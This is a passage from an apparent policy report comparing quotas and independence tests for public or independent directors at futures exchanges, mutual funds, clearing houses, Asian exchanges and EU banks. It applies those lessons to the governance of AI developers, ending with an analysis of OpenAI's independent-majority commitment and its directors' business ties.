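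These are good reasons to choose a number below 50%, but they do not explain why it should be 35% instead of 30% or 40%. The CFTC conceded that deciding how many public directors were sufficient was "not an exact process". The new figure matched the share that Hatfield had reported at CME, although the CFTC did not give this as a reason. The CFTC said an exchange could choose a higher share, and that it might change the minimum after watching how boards behaved.

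The 15-percentage-point reduction had a disproportionate effect on voting power. On a board of 20, a 50% quota means ten public directors, who can block any proposal by voting together if everyone attends. A 35% quota means seven, who need three more votes to block anything. On a board of seven, the quota falls from four seats to three, so the public directors lose their majority. The CFTC wrote that these directors would bring a "public voice" and an outside perspective, which a minority can provide. If the purpose had been to stop commercially attractive but harmful decisions, 35% would have been a much weaker choice than 50%.

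The CFTC presented the other parts of the safe harbour as partial compensation for having fewer public directors on the board. It said the smaller number made it "all the more necessary" to have a strict definition of who counted as public and an oversight committee that had a narrower job than the board and consisted only of public directors.

### Objections to having a quota at all

The exchanges' strongest objection was that nobody had shown a failure for the quota to correct. The securities industry had changed its boards after public scandals, but the CFTC identified no specific failure by a futures exchange and had found no widespread problem with the exchanges' disciplinary committees. The agency answered that it was acting early because competition and new forms of ownership had created temptations that did not exist before. It cited a court ruling that another financial regulator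 could take precautions against risks it perceived. It also argued that its inspections mostly examined past conduct and so could not guarantee good conduct in future.

This answer is reasonable, since part of a regulator's job is to prevent serious harm. But because there was no record of abuses before the quota, nobody could later judge it by whether abuses fell.

Exchanges also argued that Core Principle 15 gave the CFTC no authority over board composition. They pointed out that a separate core principle covered the boards of member-owned exchanges, and that Congress had dropped the old provision on board composition in 2000. The CFTC replied that Congress's silence was weak evidence and that public directors were a widely accepted way to reduce conflicts. A statute that mentioned directors would have avoided this dispute.

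CME argued that a duty to the public would conflict with directors' duty to shareholders. According to the Federal Register notice, shareholders of an exchange own a company that federal law already requires to serve a public interest, and every director must respect that law. This reply depends on the law, so a public director at a company with no comparable legal duty would have a weaker answer to shareholders who complained.

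Small exchanges said they lacked the conflicts of interest of large listed companies. The CFTC pointed out that one of them, the Kansas City Board of Trade, had paid a dividend of $11,000 per share in 2006. Others complained about cost, but none supplied an estimate when the agency asked for one.

### The regulatory oversight committee

The regulatory oversight committee may be the most useful part of the safe harbour. It consists only of public directors and oversees the staff who police the market. It reviews their budget, hiring, dismissal and pay, and the chief regulatory officer reports directly to it. The committee can question employees, examine documents and hire its own lawyers and experts, who should not also work for management. It reports every year on the exchange's policing to the board and the CFTC.

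These powers give the committee direct contact with the people who see misconduct first, which a quota does not provide. The committee also reviews decisions about their pay and dismissal, which gives them some protection if they investigate an important customer.

The full board makes the final decision. If an exchange's managers wanted to cut the surveillance budget by a fifth and the committee objected, the board could still approve the cut, and the public directors, with 35% of the seats, could not block it on their own. But the committee's minutes would record the objection, and the CFTC could ask why the board had ignored it. The Futures Industry Association wanted the committee to be able to hire the chief regulatory officer and approve new rules. The CFTC refused because it wanted the committee to oversee the exchange's regulatory work without managing it.

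The agency varied the share of public members according to each body's work. The oversight committee makes no commercial decisions, so it needs no industry directors. Disciplinary panels need detailed knowledge of trading, so most require only one public member. The board does both kinds of work, so its share falls between the two.

### Who counts as a public director

An exchange's board must find, on the record, that a public director has no material relationship with the exchange, meaning one that "reasonably could affect the independent judgment or decision making of the director". The director must also have none of the specific ties on a list that the CFTC shortened in 2009.

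| Tie | 2007 version | Since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the exchange | Excluded | Excluded |
| Seat on the board of a related company | Excluded, except at the parent company | Not excluded automatically |
| Member of the exchange, or officer or director of a member firm | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other job at a member firm | Excluded | Exchange's board decides |
| More than $100,000 a year from the exchange or a related company, paid to the director or the director's firm | Excluded, apart from director's fees and some deferred pay | Excluded if the payment is for legal, accounting or consulting services |
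| More than $100,000 a year from the exchange's members | Excluded | Exchange's board decides |

The list also covers ties held by a director's spouse, parents, children and siblings. The look-back period is one year. The Futures Industry Association had asked for two years and a ban on all payments from the exchange, while one exchange thought a year was more than enough.

The CFTC's definition of a public director is stricter than NYSE's definition of an independent director in some ways and looser in others. A floor trader could be independent under NYSE's rule but cannot be a public director. Someone who left a job at the exchange two years ago fails NYSE's three-year test but is not disqualified by the CFTC's list. That person may still have friends on the staff and hope to return to the industry, so the exchange's board would have to consider both under the general test.

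The general test can also cover ties that matter only when they are large enough. The CFTC discussed a farmer who uses an exchange's contracts to protect against a fall in crop prices. Using the contracts does not automatically disqualify the farmer, but if futures trading is central to the business, the board should consider whether it could affect the farmer's decisions as a director.

The safe harbour therefore combines a quota, a bright-line test and a board determination. The exchange must tell the CFTC which directors are public and why, so the CFTC can question a finding later. Unlike some financial regulators elsewhere, the CFTC does not approve candidates in advance.

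The safe harbour does little to regulate who selects public directors. The Futures Industry Association suggested that existing public directors should nominate new ones, but the CFTC let each exchange choose its own process. It did expect public directors to have the same security of tenure as other directors, so an exchange that could remove other directors only for cause could not dismiss a public director at will. Managers could still look for agreeable outsiders who had none of the listed ties.

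### The stay and the 2009 revision

The quota, which called for public directors to fill 35% of an exchange's board, did not take full effect in 2007 because the CFTC was still changing the definition of "public director". The agency proposed amendments in March, received six comment letters and then decided not to act on them. In November it suspended the whole safe harbour indefinitely.

The CFTC's *Conflicts of Interest in Self-Regulation and Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2009) ended the suspension, adopted the shorter list and gave exchanges until 27 April 2010 to comply. Exchanges had complained that the original list excluded good candidates and made it hard to know who qualified. The CFTC answered that a tie it had removed from the list could still disqualify someone under the general test, and promised to check boards' findings carefully.

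The 2009 change still gave exchanges more discretion. Suppose a candidate is a partner in a law firm that earns $2 million a year from a bank that trades on the exchange. The 2007 list would have excluded her automatically. Since 2009, the exchange's board can accept her if it finds that the bank's business would not affect her judgement. In 2007 the CFTC had said that a strict definition mattered more because the quota was smaller. In 2009 it loosened the definition's bright-line tests but left the quota at 35%.

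### Attempts to make the quota binding

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought swaps, derivatives that banks had mostly traded privately, under much closer regulation. It required the CFTC to address conflicts of interest at the venues where swaps are traded and cleared. The act also renumbered Core Principle 15 as Core Principle 16 without changing its substance.

That October, the CFTC's *Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations, Designated Contract Markets, and Swap Execution Facilities* (2010) proposed to make strengthened versions of the safe harbour binding. Exchanges would have needed a nominating committee as well as an oversight committee, and no member could have held more than 20% of an exchange's voting shares. These additions covered who chose the directors and who could outvote them, which the safe harbour had left open. The CFTC also considered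 requiring exchanges to report each time their boards rejected the oversight committee's advice. It never adopted the 2010 board requirements for exchanges.

In March 2024 the CFTC again proposed making the 35% share and the oversight committee mandatory for futures exchanges and for swap execution facilities, the platforms on which firms trade swaps. It withdrew the proposal in September 2025, leaving the existing safe harbour in place.

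### Whether the quota changed anything

The CFTC based its case for the quota on a prediction. It issued its 2006, 2007 and 2009 documents before exchanges had to comply, so those documents cannot show whether public directors led to better surveillance, tougher discipline or fewer favours for large customers.

Measuring the effect would also be difficult. The CFTC expected its 2006 proposal to apply to only 12 exchanges, far fewer than the number of companies in the Korean or British studies. Some exchanges had already made similar changes. CME, for example, already had enough outside directors to reach 35% and a committee of independent directors overseeing its regulatory work, so comparing CME before and after 2010 might show little difference even if both arrangements were valuable. The best evidence would come from committee minutes and board decisions, especially cases where public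 directors objected to something profitable.

The precedent therefore shows that a regulator can write a workable definition of a public director and persuade an industry to accept a quota, but it does not show how much the quota improves safety.

Today, a US futures exchange can satisfy the board-related part of Core Principle 16 by giving at least 35% of the seats on its board and executive committee to public directors, as defined in 2009. It must also have an oversight committee made up only of public directors and put a public member on most disciplinary panels. An exchange may use a different structure if it can show the CFTC that its regulatory decisions are protected from its commercial interests.

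## Fund boards, clearing houses and directors approved by regulators

At a US derivatives exchange, the board decides who counts as a public director, and the 35% quota is optional. Other financial regulators have tried higher quotas and stricter definitions, and some approve or appoint directors themselves. The best-documented attempt to raise a quota involved US mutual funds, and it led to two court rulings and a large body of research.

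### Why mutual funds have independent directors

A mutual fund pools the money of many investors. Legally it is a company with its own shareholders and board, but a separate firm, the adviser, usually runs it for a fee, normally a percentage of the fund's assets. The board negotiates that fee on the investors' behalf, so if the adviser's executives sit on the board, they help set their own firm's pay.

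The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent. It uses a bright-line test, which *Do independent directors and chairmen matter?* (Ferris and Yan, 2007) summarises. A director fails if they or a close relative work for the adviser, if they work for a registered broker or own 5% of one, or if they have ties to the fund's recent lawyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, can also disqualify someone over a material business relationship that the test does not cover.

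According to the law firm Sidley (2022), the Wharton Report, a 1962 study for Congress, found the original definition of an independent director too loose and concluded that independent directors typically played a minor role in a fund's affairs. Congress tightened the definition in 1970 but left the quota at 40%.

The SEC later raised the minimum share of independent directors indirectly. The Act bans certain deals that could benefit the adviser at investors' expense, such as buying newly issued shares from a group of banks that includes the adviser's affiliate. The SEC can exempt funds from these bans on certain conditions, and in 2001 it made an independent majority one of them. A fund could then keep a board that was 40% independent only if it gave up the exemptions.

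### The 75% rule and the two court decisions

In September 2003 a scandal broke over trading abuses at dozens of fund companies. Some had let favoured clients profit at ordinary investors' expense, by trading after the day's price was set or by trading rapidly in and out of funds to exploit out-of-date prices. By 2005 the industry had paid more than $3.1 billion in fines and restitution.

The SEC blamed weak boards, and its *Investment Company Governance* (2004) made the exemptions depend on a board that was at least 75% independent and had an independent chair. The commissioners split three to two on both conditions. On a typical board of six, the statute requires three independent directors, a majority requires four and the 75% rule would have required five. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, preferred two-thirds. That is also four on a board of six, so its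 compromise would have changed nothing at many funds.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that invested in mutual funds and had fund advisers among its members, sued the SEC. In the first ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit accepted most of the SEC's reasoning. The Chamber had argued that a 40% minimum in the statute ruled out a higher one, but the court read it as a floor. The Chamber also pointed out that none of the known abuses involved the deals covered by the exemptions. The judges answered that the SEC could act before the same weakness caused harm in those deals too, and that it didn't need a statistical study to justify its judgement.

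The court held that the SEC should have estimated the cost of the conditions "as best it can", even if only by giving a range or the cost to a single fund. The SEC had said it could not make a reliable estimate because funds could comply in different ways. The court also faulted the SEC for ignoring a suggestion from its two dissenting commissioners that funds disclose whether their chair was independent and let investors choose.

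The SEC replied eight days later, the day before its chairman's departure created the risk of a tie among the remaining commissioners. It kept both conditions and estimated that the extra directors would cost between $4,779 a year for each fund in a large group and $37,500 a year for a board that oversaw only one fund. These are small sums for most funds. The higher figure is about 0.004% of the assets of the average fund in Ferris and Yan's data, which was about $873 million in 2002. A quarter of funds were smaller than $46 million. For a stand-alone fund of that size, the cost would be about 0.08% of assets, which is noticeable when the average fund charged investors a total of 1.11% a year.

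The second ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (D.C. Circuit, 2006), struck down both conditions because the SEC had taken its cost estimates from a private firm's bulletins, which summarised an unpublished pay survey, without letting anyone comment on them. The SEC had also declined to reopen the record, although fund companies had offered data on their actual compliance costs. The Chamber suspected that the survey included directors who were not independent, which would have distorted the estimate, but the court did not find that the estimates were wrong. It delayed the effect of its ruling for 90 days so that the SEC could seek comments.

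The SEC asked for comments twice that year but never readopted the conditions. The 75% rule stayed in the published regulations for two decades, and *Definition of terms used in this part* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, still included it in July 2026. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance Technical Amendments* (2026) removed it on 6 August. The current rule requires funds that use the exemptions to have a simple majority of independent directors, and has no requirement for the chair.

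Some of the 2004 conditions passed without a dissenting vote and survived because nobody challenged them in court. Independent directors must choose and nominate any new ones. They must meet at least once a quarter without insiders, and they can hire their own staff and experts. Any lawyer who advises them must also be independent. These conditions cover how directors are selected and informed, which a quota does not address.

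The rulings are fairly encouraging for a future AI regulator seeking authority to impose a board quota, though the procedural requirements are quite demanding. A court accepted a board quota as a precaution, without proof that it would have prevented the scandal. But the SEC could point to a statute that already regulated fund boards and aimed to control conflicts of interest, and an agency without such a statute would be in a weaker position. An AI regulator would also be wise to publish its cost estimates early and explain why disclosure alone would not be enough.

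### Whether independent fund boards did better

Early research suggested that independent directors save investors money. *Board structure and fee-setting in the US mutual fund industry* (Tufano and Sevick, 1997) found that, among the 50 largest fund companies in 1992, fees were lower where boards were smaller and had a larger share of independent directors. A later study of closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares, found much the same.

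The SEC's *Literature Review on Independent Mutual Fund Chairs and Directors* (2006), by the agency's economists, warns that both results change depending on whether researchers count each fund separately or group the funds that one company runs. Most fund companies have a single board for all their funds. If a company has 100 funds, counting each one separately counts the same board 100 times, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

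Ferris and Yan used a much larger sample of 6,228 funds offered by 448 companies. They found no sign that funds with a higher share of independent directors or an independent chair had lower fees or better returns. The simple correlation between the share of independent directors and a fund's expenses was −0.06, which is close to zero.

The 28 fund families that regulators charged in the 2003 scandal had boards that were 77% independent on average, compared with 70% for the whole sample. Large families tended to have both more independent boards and more scandals, so this gap doesn't show that independent directors caused trouble. After accounting for size and other differences, the share of independent directors made no detectable difference to whether a family was charged.

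The result for independent chairs is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Fund families with an independent chair had about 69% lower odds of being in the scandal, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Only 28 families were in the scandal, and about three of them had an independent chair, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

A board's actions seemed to matter more than its composition. Families whose boards had a pricing committee, which oversees how the fund values its shares, had about 82% lower odds of being in the scandal. This makes sense because rapid traders were exploiting out-of-date prices. Scandals were also more likely where each independent director oversaw more funds, and where directors' pay was high for the size of the job. The average independent director oversaw 62 funds in the scandal families, compared with under 19 in the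 whole sample. These are correlations, and companies that cared about fair pricing may have been more likely to set up a committee. But the pricing committee finding fits the Blue Bell case, where the board had no food safety committee.

Studies of particular decisions show more benefit from independent directors. The SEC's economists describe research in which boards that were more independent were quicker to merge badly performing funds into other funds, more likely to replace poor managers and more likely to charge fees that discouraged rapid trading. Ferris and Yan report that the effect on mergers appeared only on boards that were 100% independent, not at the 75% level the SEC wanted.

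These findings conflict less than they seem to. Luck has a large effect on a fund's returns in any year, so a modest benefit from a better board is hard to detect. A decision to replace a manager is much easier to observe. Boards also differed too little for a strong test. Three-quarters of the funds in Ferris and Yan's sample already had boards that were at least 68% independent, so researchers mostly compared boards with a clear independent majority to boards with a slightly larger one. According to a companion memo by the SEC (2006), fund boards change little from year to year, and few studies collected more than a year or two of data.

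The research therefore gives little support for raising the share of independent directors from about 70% to 75%, and almost no evidence about raising it from 20% to 50%. An AI developer whose board consisted mostly of founders and investors would be well outside the range studied.

Fund investors can also protect themselves by leaving, which people exposed to a dangerous AI model cannot do. They can sell their shares back to the fund at the current value of its assets, and an adviser who loses enough investors loses fees. The SEC's economists point out that taxes and the difficulty of comparing funds make investors slow to leave, which weakens the pressure on advisers. But that pressure may help explain why differences between boards had so little visible effect.

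Many funds adopted independent chairs without being forced to. Fund Directions' *Two decades after SEC tried to require them, independent board chairs are everywhere* cites industry surveys in which 70% of fund boards had one by 2022, up 27 percentage points from 2004. It attributes this partly to advisers finding an independent board's decisions easier to defend in lawsuits and SEC inspections. A developer might accept independent directors for the same reason, but it would then want them to look independent and might care less whether they were.

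### Europe's rule for clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a trade and pays if one of them cannot. Its members are mostly large banks, which share the losses if a big member fails. The members want low fees and low collateral requirements in good times, while the public wants the clearing house to survive a crisis.

Article 27 of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which the European Union adopted in 2012, requires at least one third of a clearing house's board, and no fewer than two directors, to be independent. The two-director minimum matters only on boards of three or fewer.

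EMIR's definition of independence is stricter than its quota. An independent member must not have, or have had in the previous five years, any business, family or other relationship that raises a conflict of interest with the clearing house, its controlling shareholders, its management or its clearing members. That period is longer than NYSE's or the CFTC's. Because the definition covers the clearing house's owners and its main customers, the clearing members, it comes closer to requiring independence from the industry than most company rules do. A banker who left a clearing member four years ago would fail it, even if she had never met anyone at the clearing house. EMIR also bars clearing houses from linking independent directors' pay to business performance.

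Independent directors cannot block a decision with a third of the seats, but EMIR also gives them influence through a risk committee. One of them must chair the committee, which includes clearing members and their clients, with no group in the majority. If the board rejects the committee's advice, the clearing house must promptly tell its regulator. For an AI developer, a similar report could be more useful than an extra independent seat or two, since it would alert someone outside the company before a contested release.

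The clearing house first judges who is independent, and its national regulator supervises the result. EMIR combines a low quota with a demanding test but leaves selection to the clearing house.

### Exchange directors whom the state approves or appoints

India does more to control who joins the board. Under its 2018 regulations, a stock exchange must have at least as many public interest directors as directors who represent shareholders. A public interest director must have no association that, in the opinion of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), conflicts with the role. The exchange proposes candidates, and SEBI must approve them before they take office. The test is holistic and externally certified, since it depends on the regulator's own opinion.

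India's largest exchange, the National Stock Exchange (NSE), shows how little such approval can guarantee. From about 2010 the exchange let brokers place their computers in its data centre, known as co-location. Its system sent prices to the connected computers one at a time, so brokers who connected first could see them slightly sooner. A whistleblower complained to SEBI in 2015, and in 2019 SEBI ordered the exchange to give up about 6.2 billion rupees plus interest. An appeals tribunal overturned that order in 2023 and instead told the exchange to pay 1 billion rupees for a lack of due diligence, so the scale of the wrongdoing is still open to dispute.

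The public interest directors did not expose the problem, but they may not have known about it, since spotting it required a detailed understanding of how the exchange's servers worked. Their silence in a related case is harder to excuse. In 2022 SEBI found that the exchange's chief executive had shared confidential information with an outsider. Directors, including public interest directors, had learned of this in 2016 and had not reported it to SEBI, even though the public interest directors were formally independent and had SEBI's approval.

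One exchange cannot show whether approved directors are better or worse than other directors on average. It does suggest that a regulator should tell the directors it approves what they must report, and should not treat its approval as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The Hong Kong government appoints some of the directors of Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, a listed company that runs the city's stock and futures markets. The board has up to 13 members. The Financial Secretary, a senior minister, appoints six in the public interest, shareholders elect six, and the chief executive takes the last seat. The only test for the government's appointees is the minister's judgement, and management has no formal say. The six appointees are one vote short of a majority of the full board.

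Hong Kong law also requires the company to act in the public interest, and to put that interest first when it conflicts with the company's own. A government appointee who votes against a profitable plan can therefore cite a legal duty, which the retired judge in the seven-seat example could not. An obvious weakness is that the government owns about 6% of the company and wants the city to succeed as a financial centre, so its appointees may be independent of management but not of the government's commercial ambitions.

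Singapore tests the independence of an exchange's directors from management and business ties separately from their independence from shareholders, while most rules combine the two. Regulations from 2005 require a majority of the directors to be independent of the exchange's management and of business relationships with the exchange. At least one third must also be independent of all substantial shareholders, which generally means anyone with 5% or more of the votes. A majority must be independent of any single substantial shareholder. The board's nominating committee assesses each director's ties, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, must approve appointments to the board.

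In the earlier seven-seat example, the partner at an investor would pass the first test but fail the second if the investor held 10% of the votes. The company could still use him as a check on management, but could not count him towards the one third. Using two tests solves a problem that NYSE's definition leaves unsolved, and a rule for AI developers could copy them without requiring outside approval.

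### How supervisors vet bank directors

In guidelines issued in 2021, the EU's banking and markets authorities distinguish "independence of mind" from formal independence. Independence of mind means forming one's own view, questioning executives and resisting groupthink. Every director needs it, including executives and those who represent shareholders. Formal independence, which only some directors need, is the absence of present or recent ties to the bank or its management that could influence a director's judgement.

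The guidelines require large or listed banks to have a "sufficient number" of formally independent directors, but set no percentage. Smaller banks generally need at least one. Directors are presumed not to be independent if they have any of several specified ties, including 12 consecutive years on the board. The bank can still argue that a particular director's judgement is unaffected.

A bank assesses its candidates for director first, and a supervisor then vets them. The European Central Bank does this for the largest banks in the euro area. It looks at a candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and at whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs. It can interview candidates and reject them. In some countries, supervisors have traditionally checked directors only after they have taken office, when rejecting them is more awkward.

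Independence of mind is closer to what the public wants than a lack of ties, but it is much harder to assess in advance. Candidates know that interviewers want to hear them promise to challenge management. Past conduct is better evidence, particularly any occasion when the person opposed a colleague to their own disadvantage. However, someone who showed independence on one subject may not show it on others, as in the Blue Bell case.

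Vetting can also miss simpler problems, such as a lack of expertise. In 2010 Britain's financial regulator approved a Methodist minister with little banking experience as chair of the Co-operative Bank. He lacked the knowledge to supervise management, though he had no compromising ties to it. Three years later the bank had a capital shortfall of £1.5 billion.

The table sets out the rules side by side.

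| Regime | Minimum number | Independent of whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mutual funds | 40%, or a majority to use the SEC's exemptions | Adviser, brokers, recent lawyers | Fund applies the statute's list; SEC can disqualify |
| EU clearing houses | One third, and at least two | Management, controlling shareholders, clearing members | Clearing house, under a regulator's supervision |
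| Indian exchanges | As many as the shareholder directors | Anyone whose interests SEBI thinks conflict with the role | SEBI |
| Hong Kong's exchange | Six of 13 | No fixed list for government appointees | Financial Secretary |
| Singapore's exchanges | A majority; one third under the stricter test | Management; large shareholders too for the one third | Nominating committee, with regulator's approval of appointments |
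| Large EU banks | "Sufficient number" | Bank and its management | Bank, then supervisor |

### The gain from outside vetting and its dangers

An outside certifier can help most when management controls the list of candidates. In the earlier example, the chief executive's friends filled the list and the test wrongly passed 30% of them. A board with six directors labelled independent then had a 0.26 chance of a truly independent majority. Suppose a regulator with access to bank records and former colleagues could cut the wrong passes to 10%. The share of passing candidates who were truly independent would rise from about 45% to 71%, and the chance of a truly independent majority would rise to 0.77. Raising the quota could not do as much, because directors labelled independent already held six of the seven seats.

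These numbers are invented, and they depend on the assumption that the regulator's mistakes are independent of management's choices. If the regulator relied on the company's questionnaires, it would miss the same ties as the company's board, and most of the gain would disappear. The Indian case is another reason for caution, because even directors correctly found to be independent may not hear about a problem or report it.

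Political appointment is probably the most serious danger for AI developers. A government may buy a developer's models for its armed forces, want its own country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or resent a company that criticises it. Officials who can appoint directors could choose people who would approve a risky release or punish an uncooperative chief executive. A power only to reject candidates is safer, because the government cannot then put its own people on the board. It could still reject candidates until the company offered someone it liked, but published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder.

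Regulatory capture is a less visible risk. A regulator of a few very large companies will deal with the same executives for years and may need their help to understand the technology. Its staff may also hope to work for those companies. It could come to share the industry's view of who is "sensible", and would then approve the agreeable outsiders whom management prefers. Its approval would be worse than none if courts and the public took it as proof of independence. Under a law like SB 21, a regulator's finding would probably carry even more weight than a board's.

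Slow approval of new directors can leave a board in breach of its quota. If a board of seven has four independent directors and one resigns, only three of the remaining six are independent, so the board lacks an independent majority until the regulator approves a successor. Approval can take months, and the developer may face several important decisions about its models in that time. A deadline for the regulator would help, as would a reserve list of approved candidates. Letting the company fill the seat with an unapproved person would be quicker, but it would give management a reason to want the regulator to be slow.

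Directors who are independent of both management and shareholders may feel that they answer to nobody. A director with a secure term and a regulator's approval could be lazy, eccentric or simply wrong, and nobody would have much power to correct them. Hong Kong deals with part of this problem by giving the company a legal duty to put the public first, which provides a standard for judging its directors. EMIR's report to the regulator adds a record of what the risk committee advised and when the board refused to follow it. If directors served fixed terms and an outside body decided whether to reappoint them, that body could replace a director who had stopped doing the job, and management could not remove one for challenging its decisions.

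## OpenAI's independent majority and safety committee

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job four days later. Two years afterwards the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise its business on several conditions, including that independent directors hold a majority of seats on the board of its for-profit company. Unlike the Indian and European supervisors, neither attorney general vets candidates, so OpenAI's directors judge one another's ties.

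### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. OpenAI said its independent directors owned no shares in it, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board.

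On 17 November the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) and gave little further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman returned under a new board that kept D'Angelo but not Toner, McCauley or Sutskever.

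The new board hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal, and the firm attributed it to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, not to concerns about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not made dismissal necessary, and the directors had not expected the turmoil that followed. People still dispute the details, and the full review is not public. The episode is therefore much better evidence of what can happen to directors who act against a popular chief executive than of how a board would handle a dangerous AI model.

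### Whether a stricter rule would have helped

A higher quota would probably not have changed the result. Outsiders held half the seats, and with Sutskever they had the four votes they needed. A fourth outsider might have made the vote less close, but the staff could still have threatened to leave.

A stricter test might have excluded D'Angelo because Quora sold a chatbot service that used OpenAI's models. Despite that tie, he voted to dismiss Altman. Excluding him would have removed a director willing to act against the chief executive, though nobody can know how his replacement would have voted.

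If the directors were right about Altman's candour, part of their problem was that the chief executive controlled what the board learned, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. They also had no way to run the company if nearly everyone left. Many employees owned shares and expected to sell some soon at a high price, so they and the investors had similar reasons to want a quick settlement. An independent board can make a decision that managers dislike, but it needs other people to carry it out.

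Delaying a model might be easier to defend than dismissing a chief executive, since nobody would have to accept a new boss and some of the technical staff might support the delay. But three of the four directors who voted against Altman lost their seats, and their successors know this. By Coles and colleagues' measure, almost every outside director at OpenAI is now co-opted, because only D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019.

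### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. Both organisations' mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

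OpenAI had first proposed that its nonprofit have no control over the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware used that authority to negotiate. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel Delaware statement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the main points of the Delaware statement. Four of the commitments concern board and committee membership.

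| Commitment | What the number settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors on the PBC board | Most directors come from outside management | Which other ties matter; the PBC board decides |
| Audit, compensation and nominating committees made up only of independent directors | No manager sits on them | The same question, with the same board deciding |
| Safety committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | One director has no seat on the PBC board | The chair's other ties, and whether other members sit on both boards |
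| A second Foundation-only director within a year | Two directors have no seat on the PBC board | The second director's ties |

Under the memorandum, independent directors "will not be employees or members of management", which is easy to check. They must also have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", but the PBC Board itself determines whether they meet this requirement. The wording is broad because it uses "could" rather than "would", and an "interest" might include shares in a supplier or a career that depends on the AI industry. NYSE's test, by comparison, concerns ties to the listed company.

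OpenAI's rule bars current employees from counting as independent and has the board apply a holistic test to everyone else. The memorandum contains no list of disqualifying ties, no limit on payments and no look-back period, so someone who left OpenAI's management last month could in principle qualify if the board thought their judgement was unaffected. The board doesn't have to publish its findings or send them to either attorney general, whereas a US derivatives exchange must tell its regulator which directors are public and why.

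The memorandum also requires PBC directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders", when they decide on safety and security. This gives a director a legal reason to vote against a profitable release, much as Hong Kong's law does for the directors of its exchange. A director who was thinking about revenue could still give a different reason, so the duty would be hard to enforce without good records. The duty is also narrower than before. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, notes in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the mission used to come before profit in every decision, and regrets that the new duty does not clearly extend to matters such as lobbying.

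### How many directors are independent

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a report on OpenAI's compliance that lists directors' commercial interests. The table combines that list with the boards each director sits on.

| Director | Boards | Commercial interest listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Both | Chief executive; invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models |
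| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | None |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None |
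| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Joined after the list |

The PBC board has nine members, so a majority is five. Eight are not employees. If every listed interest disqualified a director, only three would be independent. OpenAI therefore meets the requirement only if its board counts at least two of the five outsiders with business interests as independent. Those five are a majority of the board that makes this decision, and each has a reason to prefer a lenient standard.

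Some of these ties are more serious than others. A large bank that buys AI services can usually find another supplier, so Vélez and Vince may risk little by displeasing Altman. Taylor chairs both boards and is chief executive of Sierra, which builds its products on OpenAI's models, so a change in prices or access could matter much more to him. Ogunlesi's listed interest is in the sector as a whole, so he may be independent of Altman but not of the industry.

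Not For Private Gain rates the independent majority as "potentially noncompliant". That seems too strong because the text lets the board decide, as the coalition acknowledges. The coalition's main objection is to the clause itself, and it has a good case. Before Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026, three of the PBC's seven directors had no listed interest, compared with three of nine afterwards. Their appointments raised the share of directors who did not work for OpenAI but lowered the share without business interests.

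If the board used the strictest definition of independence, the same three people would have to fill all three committees. Faleye and colleagues associate that workload with close supervision but weaker strategic advice. By September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the committees existed or said who sat on them.

Some possible conflicts concern a particular transaction. According to the advocates' *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Altman does not count as independent, so his investments don't affect the independent majority. D'Angelo's shares are an "interest" that the PBC board would have to weigh. The NYSE's list of disqualifying ties would not normally cover such a stake. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest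 policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have barred D'Angelo from voting on the contract.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

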